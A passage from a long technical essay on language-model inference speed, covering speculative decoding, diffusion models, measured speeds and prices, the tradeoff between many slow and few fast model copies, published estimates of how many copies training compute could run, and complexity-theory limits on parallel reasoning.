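| cold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
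| warm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "cold" too often, so the software accepts it only five times in seven, which lowers its share to 0.5. The draft model proposes "warm" and "wet" too rarely, so the software always accepts them. In 0.2 of all cases, the software rejects "cold" and replaces it with "warm" or "wet".

The same holds for any number of words. The probability that a given word is drafted and accepted is min(p, q). The probability of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all words, so the replacement step adds exactly max(0, p − q) to each word's probability. The two terms add up to p, so a poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change what the large model would write.

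If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others, a pass always yields one token, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

For a = 0.8 and n = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Each extra draft token adds less than the one before, because one rejection discards everything after it, and each also takes time to generate. The last column of the table assumes that the draft model takes 5% as long per token as the large model.

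| Drafted tokens | Expected tokens per pass | Speed relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Erdil estimates that the method can make large models up to twice as fast at the same cost. Checking four drafted tokens takes about five times the arithmetic of an ordinary pass, but the chips read the weights and start the exchanges only once, so the check adds little time as long as the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. With 300 copies on an H100, the arithmetic units are already fully busy, and the extra work would slow every copy down.

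Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding, because drafted tokens mostly need different experts, as separate copies do. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a copy running alone reads nearly five times as many expert weights in a pass that checks four drafted tokens as in one that only generates the next token. Most of the time saved comes from fewer exchanges between chips. DeepSeek still offers a speculative decoding module for V4 Pro, and adding it brings the model to 1.7 trillion weights.

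### Multi-token prediction and larger tokens

In multi-token prediction, developers train the large model to predict several tokens ahead, using small extra layers that start from its intermediate results. The software can use these predictions as a draft and check them in the next pass, without a separate draft model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict one token beyond the next, and reported that 85 to 90% of these extra tokens were accepted and that the model wrote 1.8 times as fast. With n = 1, the formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, which is consistent with that speedup after a little overhead.

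Developers could also reduce the number of tokens a task takes. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* proposes larger vocabularies, so that each token covers more text, as well as terser reasoning and programming languages designed for models to write in fewer tokens. It starts from a benchmark in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in about 1.5 seconds. With every improvement combined, such a task could take about 10 milliseconds, by the essay's guess. Nobody has tested the combination, and the speedups from improvements that reduce the same delay don't fully multiply.

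### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes many tokens in each pass without checking them one by one. A common version starts with a block of blank positions. The model predicts a token for every blank, the software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, and later passes fill in the rest the same way. If each pass fills 10 positions, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 100 passes instead of 1,000.

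Quality suffers when tokens written in the same pass depend on one another. The model gives probabilities for the tokens at each position but not for combinations of tokens. Suppose the next two words should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The first word is "New" or "Los" and the second is "York" or "Angeles", each with probability one half. If the software draws both words in one pass, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Writing "New" first and "York" in the next pass avoids the error but saves no time.

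Filling several positions at once loses little when the surrounding text already determines the tokens. If ten tokens are each 99% certain, the chance that all ten take their most likely values is at least 90%, however they depend on one another. Software can therefore fill many positions at a time in predictable passages and fewer in ambiguous ones. Code contains many predictable passages, which helps explain why developers have promoted diffusion models for programming.

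Each pass also does arithmetic for the whole block. By the estimate in "How fast one copy can produce text", an H100 can process about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights, so a block of that size adds little time when the server runs one copy. A server already busy with hundreds of copies has no spare capacity for this extra arithmetic.

In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, tested two diffusion models from the start-up Inception Labs on H100s. Mercury Coder Mini wrote 1,109 tokens a second, and the larger Mercury Coder Small wrote 737. Google reported 1,479 tokens a second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion, excluding start-up time. Gemini Diffusion did about as well as Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on coding tests, but scored 40% against 57% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two models may differ in more than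 method, so parallel writing may not explain the whole gap.

### Measured speeds

The highest published speeds for larger models come from Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed, which would then be about 54. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 for that smaller model.

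| Model | Hardware or method | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large models** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion weights | Cerebras | 981 | VentureBeat |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion weights | not stated | 78 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* |
| **Smaller models** | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000 | OpenAI |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Groq | about 300 | Patel and Singh |
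| Llama, 70 billion weights | Cerebras | 1,500 | *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* |
| Mercury Coder Mini | Diffusion on H100s | 1,109 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weights built into the chip | 17,000 | Taalas |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the chips or the service, and some are maximums. Cerebras says it runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights and precision as the standard service, so the speed does not come from a smaller or more coarsely rounded model.

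Kimi K2.6 has about 14 times as many weights as the Llama model but still runs two thirds as fast on Cerebras hardware. Speed on that hardware evidently depends more on the number of weights used per token and the number of layers than on total size.

On standard chips, companies seem to use small models mainly to lower the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the minimum speeds that OpenAI guarantees to large customers of its faster service. The minimum was 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna's output cost only a twenty-fifth as much. The two models' typical speeds may differ more than these minimums do.

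Whole tasks speed up less than token generation. In Cerebras's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as on the standard service, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. Amdahl's law can explain the difference. If generation really was 14 times as fast, about 12% of the original time for the professional tasks and 8% for the exam questions went to steps that did not speed up, such as running programs and sending data over the network. In that case, even instant generation would make the professional tasks only about nine times as fast.

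OpenAI ran into the same limit with Codex-Spark. The company rewrote parts of the surrounding software and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and the server by 80%.

### What faster service costs

Developers now sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, was up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. A million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for the larger Claude Fable 5.2, again for up to 2.5 times the speed.

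Anthropic describes fast mode as the same model configured to put speed ahead of cost, but doesn't explain how it works. Smaller batches, more chips per replica and speculative decoding could all contribute.

OpenAI has two faster tiers, Fast mode and Ultrafast. Fast mode made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI launched Ultrafast on Cerebras hardware. The table shows prices per million output tokens in November 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

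| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $80 | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $20 | $30, rising to $60 in March 2027 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $20 | $60 |

OpenAI takes 30% off the standard price of eligible GPT-6.2 Astra background requests when customers allow up to two hours for completion, and 40% off when they allow up to eight.

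Prices are only a rough guide to what speed costs to provide, because companies can charge more for a scarce service or less to attract customers. When OpenAI released Codex-Spark, it said that GPUs still delivered the most cost-effective tokens for general use. Ultrafast is scarce even at several times the standard price. In November 2026, Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026) reported that the tier ran partly on Cerebras chips and that demand far exceeded capacity, which had led to usage limits. The prices also give a rough estimate of how many ordinary copies one fast copy displaces (see "Many copies or fast copies from a fixed pool of chips").

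## Many copies or fast copies from a fixed pool of chips

A company with a fixed number of chips has to run fewer copies of a model to make each copy faster. Throughput, which is the number of copies times their serial speed, falls as the copies get faster because the chips' arithmetic units are idle for more of the time. If the company doubles the speed of each copy, it can therefore run fewer than half as many.

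### The exchange rate without delay

The simplest version of the tradeoff is the k² rule from "How fast one copy can produce text": cutting total throughput to 1/k of its original level makes each copy k² times as fast. *What will GPT-2030 look like* describes this as replacing k³ ordinary copies with one copy that is k² times as fast.

| k | Speed of each copy | Number of copies | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
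| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/27 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 25 | 1/125 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 |

A company with a million copies at 20 tokens a second could instead run 125,000 at 80 tokens a second, or 8,000 at 500.

Steinhardt starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, sets k to 5, and concludes that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. But 360,000 is a fifth of the original copies, and his rule leaves only 1/125 of them, or 14,400. Running 360,000 copies at that speed would take 25 times as many chips. On the original chips, the 14,400 fast copies would take 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

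The highest speed at full utilisation also differs between chips. By the k² rule, it is proportional to M³/C², where M is memory bandwidth and C is arithmetic speed. Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth, so this speed has tended to fall. Steinhardt's table shows a twelvefold drop from the A100 to the H100, but it uses a figure of 2,000 trillion operations a second for the H100, about twice that chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit arithmetic for both chips, the drop is about 2.3-fold. The H100 does more work in total, but it needs more copies to stay fully busy, each running more slowly.

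### The exchange rate with delay

Because of delays between chips, running a model faster takes more chips per unit of speed, and past a certain point adding chips doesn't make it any faster. Suppose a company has 26,000 H100s and serves the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections. Each group of chips holds one replica and serves 295 copies, the batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long. Erdil's simple formula then gives these totals.

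| Chips per group | Groups | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,500 | 1.9 million | 90 | 173 million |
| 8 | 3,250 | 960,000 | 156 | 150 million |
| 16 | 1,625 | 480,000 | 221 | 106 million |
| 26 | 1,000 | 295,000 | 236 | 70 million |
| 64 | 406 | 120,000 | 195 | 23 million |

Going from groups of 4 chips to groups of 26 makes each copy 2.6 times as fast, but it reduces the number of copies by a factor of 6.5 and throughput by a factor of 2.5. Under the k² rule, the same speedup would reduce the number of copies by a factor of 4.2 and throughput by a factor of 1.6.

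Most of the loss in total throughput comes near the top speed. Going from 4 to 8 chips per copy raises each copy's speed by 73% and lowers total throughput by only 13%, while going from 16 to 26 raises speed by 7% and lowers throughput by a third. Beyond 26 chips per copy, the company gets fewer copies, and each one is slower. To go faster, it needs different chips, a different model or a method such as speculative decoding.

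Under this formula, running a large model at top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest service. At the best group size, the chips spend roughly two thirds of their time waiting for each other and one third reading weights. Erdil calls this result unrealistic because the formula assumes unlimited network bandwidth. The partial results from large batches take time to send. In one of his examples, a batch of 100 adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on an eight-GPU server. Over the 320 all-reduces in the 70-billion-weight model, this adds 5 milliseconds per token, more than the formula's total of 4.2 milliseconds at top speed. Fast service therefore needs smaller batches as well as larger groups.

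Erdil's fuller model includes this cost, and he uses it to choose the arrangement that suits customers who value speed highly. To match the services on offer in 2024, he had to assume that a token's value grows roughly with the cube of its speed. The table scales up his arrangements for 16-bit models to 26,000 H100s.

| Model | Chips per group | Copies per group | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies on 26,000 chips |
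|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 127 | 69 | 413,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, speculative decoding | 6 | 73 | 95 | 316,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 | 80 | 35 | 67,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding | 23 | 26 | 71 | 29,000 |

For the smaller model in groups of 8, total output is about 28 million tokens a second, a fifth of what the simple formula gives. The larger model has about six times as many weights but produces only a twelfth as many tokens. Speculative decoding makes the larger model twice as fast and reduces its throughput by only about a tenth.

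Prices suggest a similar exchange rate. If the price per token were proportional to cost, the number of chips a copy uses would be proportional to its price per token times its speed. OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice as much per token as the standard service for up to 2.5 times the speed, so one fast copy would use as many chips as about five ordinary ones. The k² rule gives 4, and the formula with delay gives about 4.4 if the company starts from groups of 4. Anthropic's first fast mode cost six times as much for the same gain in speed, which would imply 15. However, companies can charge more for speed than it costs them.

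All these figures assume that there are enough requests to fill the batches on every chip. A company with fewer requests can use its spare chips to make every copy faster and lose hardly any output.

### Long texts reduce the number of copies

The counts above also assume short texts. If the model stores keys and values as Llama 3 70B does, each token of text takes up about 330 kilobytes of KV cache. The weights fill 140 of the 320 gigabytes of memory in a group of four H100s. The other 180 gigabytes can hold the caches of 295 copies only if each text stays under about 1,900 tokens.

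An agent working on a program can easily have 32,000 tokens of text, and the cache for them takes up 10.5 gigabytes. The next table adds the time to read every copy's cache to the simple formula.

| Arrangement of 26,000 chips, texts of 32,000 tokens | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, memory full | 110,000 | 41 | 4.5 million |
| Groups of 26, memory full | 185,000 | 38 | 7.0 million |
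| Groups of 26, 20 copies in each | 20,000 | 151 | 3.0 million |

With groups of 4, the number of copies drops from 1.9 million to 110,000 and total output falls by a factor of almost 40. Larger groups now hold more copies, because the company stores 1,000 replicas of the weights instead of 6,500 and has more memory left for caches. The company can still make each copy four times as fast by leaving memory empty, but this reduces the number of copies by nine tenths and total output by more than half.

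Compressed caches, which DeepSeek's models use, would reduce these losses. Still, any estimate of the number of copies made without specifying the length of the texts could be off by a factor of ten or more.

### How training compute sets the number of copies

AI developers own enough chips to run many copies of a model because training takes so many. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run hundreds or thousands of copies.

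A short calculation gives the number of copies. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text, so the computation that trained a model on D tokens could generate 3D tokens. If training took T seconds, and the chips do as much useful arithmetic afterwards as before, then

copies = 3D / (T × serial speed).

The number of weights doesn't affect how many copies the training chips can run, because a larger model needs more computation per token but also took proportionally more chips to train. The number of copies does depend on the amount of training data, so it tends to grow from one generation of models to the next as long as datasets do.

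The formula can be tested on Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens with 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, training would take about 64 days, and the formula gives 8.1 million tokens a second, enough for 230,000 copies at 35 tokens a second each. In Erdil's fuller model, those chips can run only about 42,000 copies at that speed. The formula's estimate is five or six times too high because generating text uses much less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than training does. Long texts would lower the count further.

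Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. They can train a smaller model for longer until it performs as well as a larger one that takes more compute to run. Epoch AI estimates that ten times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model by very roughly a factor of ten at the same performance, though only over a limited range. Other methods, such as taking many attempts and keeping the best one, save training compute but use more compute for each answer.

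### Published estimates

Steinhardt begins with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The training compute could therefore generate about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At the human rate he assumes, 380 words or about 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of work. For GPT-4 he guesses 130,000 years.

For 2030 he assumes a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which lies between two forecasts and is 33,000 times what GPT-3 used. If developers divide the increase evenly between weights and data, the data grow by the square root of 33,000, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training compute, which adds another factor of four and brings the total to about 2.5 million years. Because text may run short, he then lowers the 180 to 100 and settles on 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. (His factors multiply to about 1.4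 million, a small difference next to that range.) If the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, the same chips can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed.

He checks this against demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Assuming a few minutes of text per user, he estimates that they used 50,000 person-days of text each day. A company with 20 times as many users would already need the equivalent of a million copies at human speed to serve them.

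Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, reaches a far larger number. It assumes that a developer trains the first human-level system around 2036 with 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The training compute could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, but instead of using its central estimates, he chose values within its ranges that suited an early arrival date.

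Steinhardt's and Karnofsky's totals differ by a factor of about 170, mainly because they assume different amounts of training for a model of a given size. If a copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to write 500 tokens a minute, it has about 6 trillion weights. Training it with 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ tokens, more than 50 times the text on the indexed web. At 20 tokens per weight, the training compute would be enough for only about 1.4 million years of work, close to Steinhardt's figure. Karnofsky's system doesn't have to learn from text, and learning by trial and error could take a great deal of compute. But his hundreds of millions of copies depend on an enormous training run for a model that takes fairly little compute to run.

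In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so probably knows the planned clusters well, expects that clusters in about 2027 will be able to run millions of instances of the model they trained, each taking in information and generating actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would generate about 84 million tokens a second. At the rates in Erdil's fuller model, with short texts, this would take about 77,000 H100s for a model with 70 billion weights and 930,000 for one with 405 billion. The lower end of Amodei's range is therefore plausible for the largest clusters.

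The upper end of Amodei's range is harder to reach. At 100 times human speed, a copy would write about 840 tokens a second, several times the maximum for either model on H100s. Only specialised hardware has reached such speeds with large models, and it has room for fewer copies. The range also covers reading, though, which models do much faster than writing because they process the text in parallel.

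### What "human speed" means

These estimates all depend on how fast people are assumed to work. Steinhardt collected several rates, and the choice among them greatly affects the results. The table converts the rates to tokens, using his ratio of four tokens to three words, and compares them with a copy that writes 50 tokens a second.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Speed of the copy relative to a person |
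|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Thinking, counted in brief flashes of words | 380 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Listening to sped-up speech | 400 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Thinking, written out as full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5 |

Steinhardt uses 380 because most of the figures are close to it. The two rates for thinking come from the same study and differ elevenfold. People seem to think in fragments, and the higher rate counts the words they would need to spell those fragments out. A model that reasons in full sentences should arguably be compared with the higher rate, which makes 50 tokens a second about half human speed. Steinhardt points out that models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less than one of a person's. But models also write code and arguments with references, which people produce much more slowly than they think.

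He also counts in calendar years. A copy that runs day and night works about 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. In employee-years, the estimate of 1.8 million becomes about 8 million, and Karnofsky's 300 million becomes 1.3 billion.

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects to this kind of comparison more generally. It mainly disputes the claim that AI thinks millions of times faster than people because chips run at about a gigahertz and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. One clock cycle does nothing useful on its own, since even a read from a GPU's nearest cache takes about 30 cycles. Erdil also denies that current models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By common estimates, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a forward pass of a large model takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP, so a computer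 with the brain's capacity could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. On this view, a person does far more computation per second than one copy of a language model, and Erdil would rather compare total computation than speed.

In the comments on the post, one reader answered that AI has been far faster than people at every task it has mastered. Others disputed this. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them. Another commenter noted that developers can always make a model faster by removing layers, but its answers get worse, so a speed means little without a standard of quality.

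The objection is right about tokens but goes too far when it replaces speed with computation. If a model finishes a task in ten minutes that takes a person an hour, it is faster at that task, however little arithmetic it did. The useful comparison is

relative speed = person's time × serial speed / tokens the model needs.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and a model copy writes 50 tokens a second. If the copy needs 60,000 tokens, it finishes in 20 minutes and is three times as fast as the person. If it tries several approaches that fail and needs 600,000 tokens, it takes over three hours and is slower. Waiting for programs to run adds more time. No single multiplier converts tokens into human work, so totals of millions of "workers" are unreliable even where the chip arithmetic behind them is sound.

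### Throughput gained when nobody is waiting

Many copies now serve other software instead of a person reading along. An agent's software usually needs the complete answer before it can act, so getting the first token quickly doesn't help. Services still often apply the same latency targets to all requests. For chat, they typically aim to show the first token within 0.5 to 2 seconds and later ones every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

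Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, measured how much such targets reduce throughput. Reading a long prompt in one go makes the other copies on the same chips pause, so servers split the prompt into chunks and let the other copies write a token between chunks. But the chips have to read all the weights again for each chunk. A prompt of 64,000 tokens takes 8 chunks at a common setting of about 8,000 tokens each, or 128 chunks of about 500.

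The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. They simulated 1,000 agent sessions of ten rounds each, based on records of real tool use, and removed the pauses between rounds so the chips always had work waiting. They used small chunks as a stand-in for a strict target on the time to the first token, which is imperfect because small chunks mainly limit delays for copies that are already writing.

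| Length of text | Tokens per second, smallest chunks | Tokens per second, no chunks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,440 | 6,400 | 15% |
| 32,000 tokens | 3,490 | 5,820 | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 2,050 | 5,130 | 60% |

At the common setting, the loss is much smaller. With texts of 64,000 tokens, the chips generated 4,260 tokens a second instead of 5,130, a loss of 17%. Lian and colleagues report the same difference as 20.4%, the gain from removing the limit. With simulated human users, who pause about two seconds between requests, the loss at this setting was about 2% because the chips had spare capacity.

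The paper's headline range of 60 to 93% comes largely from other people's benchmarks with very strict targets, and its own measurements barely reach 60%. The researchers also built a version of the serving software without the limits, but it produced only 5.3% more than the standard version. They attribute part of the shortfall to the existing software, which works best with batches of a fixed shape.

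The text lengths also need some caution. At 64,000 tokens, one copy of this model has about 17 gigabytes of KV cache. Reading that much for each token, at 5,130 tokens a second, would require 88 terabytes a second, but eight H20s can read only about 32. Most texts must have been much shorter than the nominal length, or the copies must have shared much of what they read. The general pattern of larger losses for longer texts and busier chips is more credible than the exact percentages.

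The strict setting did not make each copy faster. It reached its highest output with 64 sessions at about 32 tokens a second each, while the same chips without chunks ran 128 sessions at about 40. Producing the first token quickly is separate from generating the rest quickly, and agents can give up a quick first token without slowing down.

Serial speed determines how long an agent takes to finish one long task, even when no one is watching. If the agent has to write 100,000 tokens in a row, it takes 42 minutes at 40 tokens a second and 7 minutes at 236. Lian and colleagues argue that only total output matters to agents when many sessions run at once, and this is true for a company with a long queue of separate tasks.

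## Which problems need serial steps

A company with many separate tasks can give each one to a different copy of the model. Whether several copies can share a single task depends on how much each step relies on the results of earlier steps.

Suppose a thousand copies have to find one name in a randomly ordered list of a million. Each can check 1,000 names, so together they finish in a thousandth of the time one copy would take. Now suppose each entry instead holds a pointer to another entry, and the task is to follow the pointers for 1,000 steps and report where they lead. A copy can't find the next entry until it has read the current one, so extra copies seem useless.

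Extra processors can speed up following a chain of 1,000 pointers through a table of a million entries if every entry has its own processor. In the first round, each processor goes to the entry its pointer leads to and replaces its pointer with the one it finds there, so every pointer now jumps two steps. Each further round doubles the jump, which reaches 1,024 steps after ten rounds. Following the chain takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000, but the processors do about 10 million lookups in total instead of 1,000. Linear recurrent models use the same kind of shortcut in training (see "Why machine-learning progress has relied on parallel computing").

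The shortcut fails when the list is too long to give every entry a processor. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed 600-digit number, and repeating with the result. Each result leads to the next like a pointer, but the list of possible results has about 10⁶⁰⁰ entries. Without the prime factors of the divisor, no known method reaches the billionth result much sooner than squaring a billion times in a row.

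### NC and P

Computer scientists classify problems by how solving time grows with input size, n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, with the number of processors growing no faster than a fixed power of n. Adding n numbers is in NC because processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million numbers. Following pointers through a list is also in NC.

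Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. The most likely examples are the P-complete problems. Every problem in P can be turned into any one of these, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem. The input is a list of logic gates, each combining the outputs of earlier gates, and the task is to find the last gate's output. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

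A problem outside NC can still gain from parallel hardware. A circuit of a million gates, arranged in 1,000 layers of 1,000, has a span of 1,000 steps, so 1,000 processors could evaluate it up to 1,000 times as fast as one. The two classes describe how the limits grow with problem size, but don't determine how long a particular task must take.

### The depth of one forward pass

A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits of constant depth can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size form a class called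 TC⁰, which lies inside NC.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, then a single forward pass cannot solve some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrarily large set of if-then rules contradicts itself. This result applies only to large enough inputs and mainly to exact answers, so a model with 100 layers may solve small cases easily.

Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits. Later results fit this idea. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), state-space models such as Mamba can also solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, while older recurrent networks, which can't process a text in parallel, don't have this limit.

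### How written steps add depth

The proof no longer applies once a model reads its own output, because each new token sends the earlier results through all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. At each step of the construction, the model looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate and writes the result. On the next pass, it reads that result as input and has all its layers available to compute another gate.

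A wide circuit could replace a few serial steps by trying every possible result at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 combinations, so the circuit could try them all and keep the consistent one, but for 1,000 tokens it would have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Li and colleagues and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) both conclude that steps add little if their number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the length. The steps also have to carry results forward. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that printed a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

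Li and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. One task was to track five objects through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle could solve the task. A third group learned from the same intermediate arrangements but could not write them down before answering, and it did much worse than the group that wrote. The benefit therefore came from the extra steps, not just the extra training information.

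The shuffling task is in NC. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so processors can combine 1,000 of them in pairs in about 10 rounds. A model with 100 layers should have enough depth for that. The experiment is good evidence that writing adds depth, but it doesn't show at what point a large model runs out of layers.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues claim that for many important problems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more serial steps. Their argument rests on four premises:

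1. Some problems in P are outside NC. Liu and colleagues call these problems inherently serial.
2. Important practical problems are among them, including simulating moving bodies, planning a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions.
3. A model with a fixed number of layers, run once, can solve only problems in TC⁰.
4. A shallow model can make up for missing depth only by becoming exponentially wider, which nobody can afford.

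If all four are true, larger cases of these problems need deeper models, recurrence or more written tokens, and extra copies can't replace them.

The first premise is the unproved conjecture about NC and P. Support for the second is uneven, and strongest for certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their neighbours. One such automaton, Rule 110, has only eight rules but can carry out any computation, so predicting its later rows is as hard as the circuit value problem. Billiard balls can also act as logic gates on a suitably arranged table.

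The case that mathematics needs serial steps is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that a school word problem is a network of calculations in which later ones use earlier results, much like the circuit value problem. But a word problem with ten calculations needs a chain of at most ten steps, and its resemblance to the circuit value problem doesn't show that a typical word problem is hard to parallelize.

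Liu and colleagues accept two objections. First, the theory concerns the worst case, and a parallel method may work for most cases in practice. A billiard table set up as a computer is hard to predict, but few tables are set up that way. Second, an approximate answer may need far fewer steps. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, and planning software often looks only a limited number of moves ahead.

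Experiments on control tasks give the hypothesis some support. Liu and colleagues cite one in which networks learned to move a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers, each 256 numbers wide, did better than one with 4 layers, each 4,096 wide. Depth can help for other reasons, though, such as making a network easier to train.

They also prove that a diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network can still solve only TC⁰ problems, however many passes it makes. If this applied to diffusion language models, their speed would come with weaker reasoning. However, the theorem excludes cases where the space of possible solutions grows, so it may not cover models that write long answers.

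The hypothesis is not meant for problems harder than P, where the amount of computation matters more than the order in which it is done. Many of these problems are searches, such as finding a proof among a huge number of candidates, and a search can be divided among model copies.

### Why a checker favours many attempts

The simplest way to use many copies on one question is to let each try it independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly.

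| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A correct attempt is useful only if something can identify it. A test suite can do this for a program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof. Without a checker, developers often take the most common answer, which is called majority voting. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, while a perfect checker needs only one correct attempt.

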